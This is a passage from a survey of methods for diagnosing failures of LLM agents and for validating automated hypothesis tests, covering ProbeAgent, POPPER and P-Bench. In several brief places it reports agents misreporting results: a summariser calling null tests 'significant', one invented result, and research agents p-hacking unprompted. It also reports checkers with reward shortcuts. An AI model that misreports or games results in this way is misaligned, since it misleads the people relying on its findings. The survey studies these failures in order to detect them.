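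Attribution can also be useful without being right about every failure. In 2025, all three simple methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure, although they rarely found the exact step. A developer deciding which agent to improve first only needs to know which one causes the most failures. The result could still be misleading if a model systematically blames one kind of agent, so the developer should compare it with a sample of human labels.

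### Guessing from position alone

Naagarajan and Streif mainly object that a method can score well without reading anything. In three of their sets of customer-service failures, always naming the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, and GPT-4o as a judge did worse each time. The last step is so often right because, when an agent simply gives up, no step has ruined the run, so the label goes to the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

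They therefore propose reporting the positional lift,

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule,

where the rules always name the first, the middle or the last step. A rule that ignores the content can't have a positive lift except by chance, as long as the benchmark picks the best positional rule on one half of the failures and scores it on the other.

This correction weakens the early results on Who&When. On Magentic-One, always naming the last step is right in 12% of cases, more than Zhang and colleagues' best reported result of 8.8%. On the generated systems, always naming the first step is right in 16%. Combining these two rules would give about 15% over the whole benchmark, compared with 14.7% to 17.9% for the three 2026 models in Deng and colleagues' study when they read the whole log at once.

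The better published methods reach accuracies of up to 52% on the generated systems and 28% on Magentic-One, well above 16% and 12%, and Naagarajan and Streif, who list these results, accept that several of the methods have real skill. The accuracies of 67% to 96% also come from failures in which agents mostly gave up. In another set, where agents more often made harmful changes, the last step was the correct answer in only 15% of cases. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures whose decisive step replay had confirmed, the accuracy of the positional rules fell almost to chance.

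So the objection applies mainly to accuracy figures reported without a positional baseline. Jin and colleagues include one for Who&When Pro, where always naming the first step scored 7%. Picking a step at random scored 26% because the runs are short. An accuracy of 60% is therefore less impressive there than it would be on Magentic-One, where a random guess is right in only about one case in 20.

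### Does a diagnosis help to repair the run?

A developer may not care whether a diagnosis matches an expert's label if it helps make the system work. AgentDebugX detects a failure, traces it to its source, turns the diagnosis into advice and uses that to rerun the task. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, it reportedly repaired 13 of 73 failed runs with one rerun each, while three older self-correction methods each repaired between 4 and 6.

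That would raise the agent's overall accuracy from 55.8% to 63.6%, but some of the 13 might have succeeded on a second attempt without any diagnosis. If the agent had the same 55.8% chance on every question, a plain rerun would fix about 41 of the 73 failures. If it always solved some questions and never solved the others, a plain rerun would fix none. The true number is between these two, and we can't work it out from overall accuracy alone.

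The older methods also give the agent another attempt, so their 4 to 6 repairs suggest that a plain rerun wouldn't achieve much here. But bad advice can spoil an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, so a comparison with a plain rerun is still needed. With only 73 runs, even the difference between 13 and 6 could be due to chance.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) compares plain reruns, which restart the task without any information from the failed run, with other methods on 536 failures. One of the other methods uses a critic agent to review the failed output and guide a new attempt. The paper also measures how often the original failure comes back. If a failure often disappears by itself, a successful rerun is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

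*CUADebug* (2026) separates finding the step at which an error occurred from explaining the error, which repair tests usually combine. It restarts failed runs of computer-operating agents one step before the error. For most of the methods compared, a person chose the restart point, so the runs differ only in the explanation the agent receives. In a separate condition, a model produces both the step and the explanation, as an automatic system would have to. The study also counts runs in which the agent avoids the old error but makes a new one, which a success rate alone would not distinguish from runs that repeat the old error.

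A correct diagnosis may not be enough for a repair. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) gave models a graph of the errors in 100 failed runs and asked them to try again. On difficult research questions, the graph could point to a mistake in reasoning that a model would not find just from learning that its answer was wrong. The benefit was less reliable for code, where the model had one attempt at a new patch. Each benchmark had only 29 to 36 runs, and the paper calls the results "directional rather than statistically decisive".

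Deng and colleagues found better evidence by testing agents on tasks they had not learned from. They started with Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for future ones. They substituted DeFA for its failure analysis and changed nothing else. The agents learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks and then attempted 100 others. In all four combinations of model and starting instructions, accuracy on the new tasks was higher with DeFA than with the original analysis, by 6 to 15 percentage points and by 9 on average.

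A lucky second attempt can't explain this gain, because the agents had not tried the new tasks before. With 100 tasks per combination, a difference of 6 points could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains in all four combinations. Both versions analysed failures, so the comparison shows only the value of a better diagnosis over a worse one, and only for spreadsheets. It also doesn't show that any particular diagnosis was correct, since a wrong explanation can still lead to useful advice. Checking the diagnosis of one failure would require correcting the suspected step in the original run and seeing whether the run then succeeds. New tasks can test a more general claim, such as that an agent tends to make a certain kind of mistake.

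## Testing a diagnosis by building new tasks

A diagnosis made by reading the trajectory of a failed run is only a hypothesis, because several explanations often fit the same trajectory. *JarvisGUI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, gives the example of an agent that switches to the next device before a file has finished uploading. The agent may have forgotten where the file should go, clicked the wrong button, or misread the screen and assumed the upload was complete. Its actions look the same in all three cases, but a developer would have to fix something different in each.

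*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnoses of failed Magentic-One runs by correcting the suspected step, with three reruns per correction. A diagnosis counted as validated if at least two reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns but got hardly any further. Of 234 diagnoses, 49 were validated, 16 were partly validated and 46 were refuted.

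The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction. In one case, DoVer told a web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for scrolling that far.

Even a successful correction applies to only one run. To find out whether the agent tends to make the same mistake elsewhere, a developer needs other tasks where that mistake could occur.

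### From one failure to sibling tasks

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, describe a system that builds such tasks automatically. In their example, an agent has to compute a total and save it in a report. It computes the total and stops, so there is no report. The agent may have a habit of stopping once it knows the answer, or something about this task may have got in the way. ProbeAgent tries to find out in five steps:

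1. Build a task. The system starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed once. A language model receives the instructions, the files and the checker, which is the program that decides whether a run succeeded. It builds a variant with a different setting but the same question and required outcome.
2. Validate the task, to make sure that it can be solved and that its checker rewards the right thing.
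3. Run the agent and explain any failure. A model reads the trajectory and names the wrong or missing action, the point where it happened, the condition that triggered it and the correction. Here the agent omitted the save, after the computation, in a task that required a file, and it should have written that file.
4. Build sibling tasks. These keep the suspected trigger and change other things, such as the subject, the data or the output format. If the original task was to analyse a table, a sibling might ask for a database query, again with a result that the agent must save. Siblings go through the same validation.
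5. Run the same agent on the siblings. A model compares each new trajectory with the explanation and decides whether the same error has recurred. Another omitted save counts, but a wrong total or an unsuccessful attempt to write the file does not.

Let m be the number of siblings tested and ρ the number in which the error recurs at least once. ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour if

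m ≥ 3 and ρ/m ≥ 2/3.

With exactly three sibling tasks, the error must therefore recur in two of them. The agent normally gets three attempts at each task, but repeated errors on one sibling count only once.

### Validating the tasks

A faulty task can make a sound agent appear to fail. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of ProbeAgent, tested single answers from language models and used only questions with verifiable answers. A task for an agent has more parts that can be wrong. In the coding benchmarks, even tests written by a project's own developers were often wrong.

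ProbeAgent first runs two simple checks on every new task. A reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. If g is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the conditions are

g(reference) = 1 and g(nothing) = 0.

A model then reviews the instructions, the environment and the checker. It can read everything but can't run or change anything, and it must give evidence for its objections. If it rejects the task, the builder can revise it for up to five rounds or 30 minutes.

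In 1,451 build rounds, the two runs ruled out 349 candidates. The reviewer rejected another 638, more than half of those that had passed both runs. The reviewer's most common objection, raised in 565 rounds, was that the candidate had a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work.

Suppose the checker only tests whether a file called "report" exists. The reference solution passes because it writes a report, and the agent that does nothing fails because it doesn't. An agent that saves an empty file with that name would also pass, but neither run tests that shortcut.

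For the same reason, the two runs can't detect a checker that is too strict, as long as it accepts the reference solution. In 255 rounds, the reviewer found that the checker required something the instructions didn't mention. The runs also don't show whether the builder has kept to the original task. In one case, the builder turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task. The runs could miss such a change because a reference solution written for the new task could still pass a checker written for that task.

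The reviewer is an LLM judge, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many of its objections were right. They inspected 20 tasks that had passed every check. Six of these (30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%) had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, including one with a wrong answer. Some checkers required an exact spacing that the instructions didn't mention. An agent can do tasks like these correctly and still be marked as failing.

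Models often write checkers that are too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for agent tasks, then ran the checkers on solutions known to be good or bad. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also builds ProbeAgent's tasks, wrote checkers that rejected 96.0% of the bad solutions but accepted only 56.8% of the good ones.

ProbeAgent probably does better than that because it has a reference solution, which the models in this study lacked. For nine of the models, Yin and colleagues traced the wrong rejections and found that 88% to 96% came from checkers that rejected every solution. Running a reference solution through such a checker would immediately show that it was faulty.

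Testing a checker on one good solution would not reveal that it rejects the others. One model wrote a checker for a repair to Django and tested it on a repair in a single file. The checker passed that test but rejected correct repairs that changed a different file. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they would all have relied on the same assumption about where the repair belongs.

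Other evidence points to checkers that are too weak. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a model audited three collections of task environments and flagged the checker as too weak in 40%, 51% and 67% of the environments. The two findings are compatible, since someone reading a checker can spot shortcuts that no solution in a test set uses. Over-strict checkers seem the more serious problem for ProbeAgent, because they give it failures to explain that never happened. When a weak checker accepts a shortcut, ProbeAgent misses a real failure.

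In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) validated the official checkers of several benchmarks more strictly, using more than two runs. For customer-service tasks, they also removed the last database change from an agent's run. In the report example, this would be like a run that computes the total but never saves it, which is the behaviour the checker has to catch. They also deleted single checks from a checker to see whether any of their test runs revealed that the check was missing, and they resolved by hand every verdict that contradicted the expected one.

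### What the siblings showed

Huang and colleagues report sibling results for 239 explanations. The search budget ran out before 120 of them reached testing. The other 119 received these verdicts:

| Verdict | Siblings tested | Recurrence | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least 3 | In two thirds or more | 20 |
| Weak | At least 3 | In some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
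| Task-specific | At least 3 | In none | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than 3 | Not considered | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, 51% had no support in any new task and only 21% met the criterion for agent behaviour. A model had proposed all of them after reading the whole trajectory and the checker's feedback. A developer who acted on all of them would probably have spent much of their effort on errors the agent seldom makes.

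The test can't establish that an error is "task-specific", because an error may fail to recur for several reasons. One is that the diagnosis is wrong. For example, the agent may have left out the save because it ran out of time, and sibling tasks with quicker computations would then not reproduce the failure. In one configuration, Claude Sonnet 5 in the agent framework Terminus 2, the agent ran out of time in 46% of runs.

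The diagnosis may also be right about the original run, where the mistake depended on a difficulty specific to that task, such as a long instruction that mentions the report only once. Or the sibling may be a poor test, because it lost the trigger or because the agent failed before the trigger mattered. For example, an agent that never finishes the computation has no total to save, but the rule still counts that sibling as one in which the error did not recur.

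Chance matters too. If an agent makes an error in a share q of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that it never appears in three attempts at each of three siblings is

(1 − q)⁹.

An error that occurs in one run out of ten would be labelled "task-specific" 39% of the time and "agent behaviour" only 18% of the time. An error that occurs in 30% of runs would be labelled "agent behaviour" about 73% of the time, since one recurrence in three attempts is enough for a sibling to count. So the test is reasonably good at recognising frequent errors but gives little information about rare ones.

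When an error recurs, the test supports the claim that the agent makes that error in tasks with the suspected trigger. It doesn't show that the trigger causes the error, because ProbeAgent builds no matching tasks *without* the trigger. According to one of its descriptions, when the required output is a JSON file (a common format for structured data), the agent keeps researching until the run ends and never creates the file. If every sibling task asks for a JSON file, the test can't show whether the format contributes to the error. Running the same tasks with a plain text file as the required output would show whether it does.

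Sibling tests also cover only part of what the system produced. ProbeAgent collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent framework and sorted them into 565 groups by suspected cause. For 536 of these groups, it wrote a description that passed its own check. Only 161 groups have any connection to a sibling test, and 33 of those have the verdict "agent behaviour". Nearly two thirds of the groups contain a single failure. Most of the descriptions are therefore still untested hypotheses, and sibling tests often failed to support hypotheses of this kind.

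### Agreement between models and the human check

The paper's main accuracy figure, 88.5%, applies to the descriptions, not the verdicts on recurrence. Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. A model then used the descriptions to assign each failure that had been set aside to a group, or to none. A model also compared each assigned failure with the first member of its group, and judged that the two had the same cause in 88.5% of cases.

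GPT-5.6 Sol made both decisions, so the figure measures how consistently the model answers two differently worded questions. It would stay high even if the model misunderstood a type of failure in the same way both times. The figure excludes failures that matched no description.

The human check is smaller but more independent. Two annotators each looked at 30 failures, paired once with the assigned description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions as accurate and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 descriptions from other groups (83.3%).

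The annotators judged whether a description fitted what had happened in a run, but not whether the error would happen again. A model's output determines that, and therefore all the verdicts on the 94 explanations, and the paper reports no human check of that model.

Language models are involved in nearly every step. GPT-5.6 Sol builds and reviews the tasks, explains and compares the failures, and writes the descriptions. It was also one of the models tested. Only the runs themselves, most of the checkers once they are written, and the arithmetic behind the verdict don't depend on a model's judgment. These parts are valuable because a mistaken diagnosis can't make an agent repeat an error, but a model chose which runs to make and interprets the results.

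A modest outside audit can show how much such a system's own checks overestimate its results. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system that generates web tasks and estimates from its own checks that 94.8% of them can be completed, while the researchers' audit put the share at 91.7%. A similar audit of a few dozen recurrence decisions would make ProbeAgent's results much easier to interpret.

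### When the test gives away the answer

Checks that run real experiments can still mislead if the experiment contains the answer. Zhu and Chang found this problem in their own work and report it in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026). Their agent is a program that makes decisions in a simulator as demand and stock levels change, not a language model. Each of its 24 components handles one combination of time period, stock level and part of the market.

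Zhu and Chang planted faults in some components and had a debugger look for them using only summary data. The debugger turns each discrepancy into a conflict, which is a set of components that must include at least one faulty one. It then searches for the set with the lowest total weight that includes a member of every conflict. If the conflicts are {A, B} and {B, C} and all components have equal weight, the answer is {B}. They expected an exact search for this set to beat a greedy one, which adds whichever component looks best at each step.

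The two searches returned the same answer in all 12 development cases and found the planted fault in 9 of them. These results were not enough to show that the debugger was good or that the two search methods were equally good, because some of the debugger's rules each referred to a single component. An audit showed that the planted pair of components could be identified from those rules alone in 9 of 9 cases. With those rules removed, the debugger still succeeded in 8 of 9 cases.

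The debugger succeeded because one kind of probe also revealed the answer directly. The probe altered exactly one component, and the debugger then asked about that same component, so the response became a conflict with a single member, such as {B}, which leaves the search no choice. These probes identified the planted pair in all nine cases, and no conflicts remained once the debugger had accepted the forced choices. Neither search had therefore ever solved a problem that required a choice.

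Checking the code of the two searches would not have revealed this, since both worked correctly. Zhu and Chang recommend checking whether any real decision remains after all the forced conclusions have been drawn. If none ever does, the results can't show that one search method is better than another, or that either is any good.

ProbeAgent could have a related problem. The model that builds a sibling is given the diagnosis and is supposed to create conditions in which the error can recur. It might make the instruction to save the report so hard to find that almost any agent would miss it. The error would then recur because of how the task was built, but it would be attributed to the agent. Huang and colleagues leave siblings out of their comparison of different agents because the siblings exist to reproduce one agent's failure. Running a few other agents on them would still be a useful control.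 If those agents all fail to save the report, the task is the more likely cause.

### Abstaining when the evidence is insufficient

If the decision agent rarely gets into the situations that a component handles, summary data can't show whether that component is faulty, and removing a leaked answer doesn't supply the missing evidence. Zhu and Chang therefore rebuilt their debugger so that it can abstain, or return no verdict.

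The debugger must pass two data checks before it gives a diagnosis. The first uses 15 separate batches of data from the agent without a fault, and requires a component to have at least 12 relevant observations in at least 14 of them. The second requires the same amount of data from the current agent, in the same batches, so that the two sets of data are comparable. The debugger tests whether the agent's behaviour has changed only after both checks pass.

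Zhu and Chang fixed these rules before the final experiment. They examined each of the 24 components under three levels of demand, which makes 72 combinations. The debugger abstained on 17 at the first gate and on one more at the second, leaving 54. In a separate run without any faults, it raised no stable false alarm on any of the 20 components that had passed the first gate. Zero out of 20 doesn't mean that the rate is zero. The highest rate p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level solves

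(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 13.9%.

Detecting a planted fault depended mainly on how often the agent had used the altered part of its decision rules, and less on how large that part was. A fault that affects many situations can be almost undetectable if the agent never meets them. This supports measuring evidence by what the agent did. The experiment showed that the gates keep false alarms down, but it didn't test whether the new debugger can name the faulty component, so it doesn't show that the gates repair the original diagnosis.

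*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that a checker that may abstain needs two scores, its coverage and its error rate on the cases it accepts. With the error rate alone, a checker could look perfect by answering almost nothing. The same paper cites evidence that language models often answer without enough information and that their stated confidence is unreliable. Zhu and Chang's gates avoid this problem by counting observations instead of relying on a model to assess whether it has enough information.

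ProbeAgent returns "unverified" when the agent has attempted fewer than three sibling tasks for an explanation, but it counts attempts in which the agent never got far enough to make the error. A stricter rule would count a sibling task only if the agent reached the suspected trigger, for instance by finishing the computation so that it had a total to save. Under that rule, some of the 48 explanations labelled "task-specific" might turn out to be untested.

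## Testing scientific hypotheses with a limit on false positives

Chance can make an agent's error seem to recur or a useless drug seem to work. Suppose 50 patients take a new drug, 50 take a placebo, and average blood pressure falls by 3 points more in the first group. The drug may have caused the difference, or the first group may have happened to include more patients whose blood pressure was about to fall anyway. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Researchers choose a limit α in advance, often 0.05 or 0.1, and accept the effect as real if the p-value is no higher than α.

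A Type I error is accepting an effect that doesn't exist. If the p-values are valid, this happens for at most a share α of the drugs that do nothing. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect.

The limit holds for one analysis. An agent can test all the patients, then only the women, then only those over 60, then everyone except a few outliers, all within minutes. If it runs k independent analyses of a useless drug, the probability that at least one of them finds an effect is

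1 − (1 − α)^k.

If there is no real effect and the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 0.1 is 41% for five analyses and 88% for 20. Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the real figures would be lower, but usually still well above 10%. An agent that reports only its best result will therefore report many false effects, even if its code is correct.

### How POPPER accumulates evidence

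Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system called POPPER that can run one test after another and still limit Type I errors. It checks claims such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". (Interleukin-2, or IL-2, is a protein that carries signals between immune cells.) Each round has four steps:

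1. A design agent proposes a test. It knows the results of earlier tests, but of the data it sees only descriptions, such as column names and an example row.
2. An LLM judge scores the test's relevance to the hypothesis from 0.1 to 1. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose something else.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python and returns a p-value.
4. A fixed formula converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it continues until it has used up its budget of three or five tests.

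The formula is

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, the formula κp^(κ−1) becomes 0.5/√p, so p-values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01 give e-values of 0.5, 1 and 5. An e-value can't be negative, and its average is at most 1 when there is no effect. The formula meets this condition because, without an effect, valid p-values are either spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average exactly 1, or tend to be higher, which makes it lower.

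To see why the agent may stop whenever it likes, imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and stakes everything on each round of a game that is no better than fair. Her average fortune never rises above €1, whatever rule she uses to decide when to leave, as long as she can't see the future. The product E of the e-values behaves like her fortune. If E reached 10 in more than 10% of cases without an effect, its average would exceed 1, since it is never negative. In general, when there is no effect,

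P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. At α = 0.1, a single standard test accepts an effect with a p-value of 0.1, but POPPER needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach a product of 10 in one test.

The ZAP70 run had four tests. The e-values in the table follow from the p-values with κ = 0.5, and the last column gives the totals that Huang and colleagues reported.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Printed total |
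|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | none | ? | none |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value. Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records such a test as a failed attempt and moves on, but skipping it here would give a total of 2.67 × 23.06 = 61.5. The printed total of 30.78 fits only if the failed test was given a p-value of 1, and so an e-value of 0.5, which gives about 30.7 (the difference is rounding). In another run, POPPER explicitly entered p = 1 for a test it couldn't carry out.

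Either total is well above 10, so the verdict on ZAP70 is the same. Counting failed tests as 0.5 is still safer than skipping them. Suppose failures were skipped and an agent could look at the data and declare every test with a p-value above 0.25 a failure. When there is no effect, the average multiplier would then be 1.25 instead of 1. Over five tests, that would grow to about 3, and the limit on Type I errors would rise from 10% to 31%.

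### What the guarantee assumes

The proof has three assumptions:

1. If the main hypothesis is false, no individual test has a real effect to find.
2. Each e-value averages at most 1 in the absence of an effect, even given all the data the agents have already used. The data must also have played no part in training the models.
3. The decision to stop depends only on results so far.

A simple program makes sure of the third. The other two depend on what language models do.

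The first assumption failed in a run on the gene LCP2, although the verdict was correct. POPPER accepted the claim that LCP2 regulates IL-2, and the e-values of its tests multiplied to 22.7. One test, which found that LCP2 is more active in immune tissue than elsewhere, had an e-value of 55.7. Without it, the product would have been 0.41. But a gene can be active in immune tissue for many reasons, so this test can succeed even if the gene has nothing to do with IL-2. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for that reason.

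The LLM judge is supposed to catch such tests, but it gave this one 0.8, enough to pass. Its instructions cover how relevant a test is, how strong the evidence would be and how clear the mechanism is, but not whether the test could succeed even if the hypothesis is false. The design agent's instructions do cover that, but the agent is then assessing its own proposal.

The second assumption looks doubtful in a run on the gene GRAP2. All four tests used the same table of gene activity, and three of them measured the same correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 in slightly different ways. Once the first of these found a correlation, the others were likely to find it too. POPPER multiplied the results as if each were new evidence and reached 20.9. Entering one p-value of 0.03 three times would give 24, so a modest result can pass the threshold just by being repeated.

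Training data could cause a similar problem. POPPER's biological tables come from well-known public databases, and a model trained on papers about them may be able to predict which tests will succeed.

To measure Type I error, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns of the data, which breaks any real relationship between them. They set the limit at 10% and used three benchmarks: DiscoveryBench, with 86 hypotheses from six fields, and two sets of claims about genes, one on IL-2 and one on interferon-gamma, another immune signalling protein. The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table omits the interferon-gamma set, on which POPPER had a Type I error of 8.5% and a power of 59.1%, about as good as its results on IL-2.

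| Version | Type I error, DiscoveryBench | Type I error, IL-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the relevance judge | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| With o1 as the model | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65.4% | 33.6% |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

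Fisher's method is an older way of combining p-values that requires independent tests and doesn't allow testing to stop at an arbitrary point. The e-values clearly helped, but POPPER with Haiku used the same formula and threshold and still accepted 78% of the false claims about IL-2. The 10% limit is mathematically guaranteed only if the models carry out their part of the procedure correctly, which has to be tested empirically.

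Even the good results may be too favourable, because false hypotheses are easier to reject when the data are shuffled. In real data, a gene that doesn't regulate IL-2 may well be active in immune tissue, and it would then pass the test that decided the LCP2 run. Shuffling removes the link between the gene and immune tissue, along with all the others. A harder check would use real data on genes that experiments have shown not to affect IL-2.

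A low Type I error rate also doesn't mean that most accepted claims are true. The formula for precision applies here, with power as the recall and the Type I error rate as the false-alarm rate. POPPER's IL-2 figures give a precision of 44% if one hypothesis in ten is true, and 7% if one in a hundred is. Huang and colleagues also warn about this. They suggest testing each of M hypotheses at α/M to keep the probability of any false acceptance below α. For 100 hypotheses, that raises the threshold from 10 to 1,000, which would greatly reduce power.

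### Experts and errors

Nine people who had or were working towards advanced degrees, most of them experienced in analysing genetic data, attempted 18 of the IL-2 tasks, half of which had no real effect. They had to use the same data as POPPER and could not look up the answer. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests, and its Type I error and power did not differ significantly from theirs.

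With nine tasks of each kind, that comparison could have detected only a very large difference. Someone who made no Type I errors on nine tasks could still have a true error rate of up to 28%. The evidence for the time saved is stronger.

OpenAI's model o1 sorted 128 failed runs into categories, and people agreed with 28 of the 30 labels they checked. The most common problem was misreading a p-value (35.9%), followed by ineffective tests (28.1%), tests that broke the first assumption (17.2%) and faulty implementations (8.6%). There was one case of invented results.

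The false claim about RAB39A was accepted because the execution agent ran the wrong test. The design agent had proposed testing whether variants near RAB39A affect immune traits linked to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one kind of white blood cell, and returned a tiny p-value. The relevance judge could not have caught this, because it assesses the proposal before the execution agent runs the test. A second check that compared the finished code with the proposal might have caught the error.

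Models can also misreport correct arithmetic. In the LCP2 run, two tests ended with p = 1.0, one of them because the execution agent wrongly treated the gene as missing from the table. The model that wrote the summary described these tests as showing a "strong correlation" and "significant physical interactions".

### Should an agent try to refute a hypothesis first?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. On this view, an agent should first look for the result that would be hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. This matters more when analyses are quick to run, because an agent that can run dozens will nearly always find some that fit the hypothesis.

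POPPER follows this advice only in part. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, so a successful test counts as evidence for the claim under investigation. An unsuccessful test at worst halves the product, and enough strong results from other tests can make up for it. A more demanding test of the LCP2 claim would be to switch the gene off and see whether IL-2 production changes. The benchmark's correct answers come from an experiment of roughly this kind, but POPPER could use only existing tables.

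However, an agent that treated the first LCP2 test as decisive would have rejected a true claim because it had overlooked a row in a table. A failure to find an effect is informative only if the test had enough power to find it. The instructions for POPPER's summaries require the verdict "False" whenever the evidence falls short of the threshold, regardless of the test's power, so "Not established" would be more accurate.

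### Whether the p-values are right

All of these results come from models released in 2024. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models produce valid p-values, which POPPER's formula assumes it is given. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. An agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical method, runs it and reports a p-value and a conclusion. A program compares both with a reference analysis that experts have checked.

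One task is to test whether tumour purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample, rises or falls with the number of mutations. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in the data but fitted a straight line anyway, and those few points produced a highly significant result. A test that uses only the rank order of the values, and so limits the influence of extreme ones, finds no significant relationship. GPT-5.4's code ran without error, so checking only for crashes would not have caught the problem.

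P-Bench counts a p-value p as close to the reference p* if the conclusion is right and

|z(p) − z(p*)| < 0.5, where z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The conversion makes differences between small p-values visible. If the reference is 0.01, for example, anything from about 0.002 to 0.038 is close enough.

| Model | Easy tasks, right conclusion | Easy tasks, p-value also close | Hard tasks, right conclusion | Hard tasks, p-value also close |
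|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The hard tasks require more complex methods or contain deliberate flaws in the data. Getting 58% of conclusions right is poor, since random guessing would get half right, although this counts runs without a readable answer as wrong. The p-value columns matter more than the conclusions for a system like POPPER, because it uses the size of each p-value. A p-value that is a hundred times too small makes the e-value ten times too large.

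Miao and colleagues accept that several methods can be defensible for the same question, but the benchmark has only one reference for each, so a result that doesn't match it isn't necessarily wrong. The scores also combine false effects with missed ones, so they can't be read as Type I error rates.

The researchers built Fisher-R1 by training Qwen2.5-Coder on 8,642 artificial tasks. A program generated the data for each task and calculated the right answer, and 90% of the reward depended on how close the model's p-value was to that answer. The scoring used no LLM judge. Fisher-R1 roughly matches GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. Fisher-R1's 2.5-point lead on hard tasks is a difference of only five or six tasks and could be chance.

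For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, most of the gain came from a drop in technical failures, from 43.5% of runs to 8.5%. Runs with an unsuitable method fell less, from 11.8% to 6.8%, but this understates the improvement in method because many more runs now got far enough to choose one. Among runs without a technical failure, the share with an unsuitable method fell from about 21% to 7%.

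### Searching for a significant result

Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is known as p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites two studies which found that autonomous research systems often do this without being told to. The analysis of POPPER's failed runs found no p-hacking, perhaps because every unsuccessful test lowers the product, so trying another test can move the result further from significance.

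POPPER's formula doesn't protect against a search *within* one test, however. In the LCP2 run, the execution agent searched the gene's associations with immune traits and picked the one with the smallest p-value, 0.0000666. It then rightly multiplied this by 1,414, the number of traits in the table, to correct for having chosen the smallest. That gave 0.094 and an e-value of 1.6. Nothing in the system required this correction, and without it the e-value would have been 61 and POPPER would have accepted the hypothesis immediately.

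Researchers normally guard against p-hacking by preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. This doesn't work when a language model does the measuring, for instance by classifying thousands of texts. The model already exists, so a researcher can try many prompts in private and then preregister the one that gives the desired result.

Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a list of eligible model families, and then using the first eligible model released afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. In the period they studied, a researcher would have waited two weeks on average for such a model.

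They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, on two tasks where the right answer was that there is no effect:

- Models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI. All of them predate public chatbots, so the share written by AI should be zero. A combination counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI-written.
- Models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day should win about half the time, and 53% counted as a hack.

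Small changes in format could greatly affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received ten at once. The next model with valid answers did not repeat the error. Overall, the next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. In the part of the study that the researchers had themselves preregistered, it failed to reproduce six of seven hacks.

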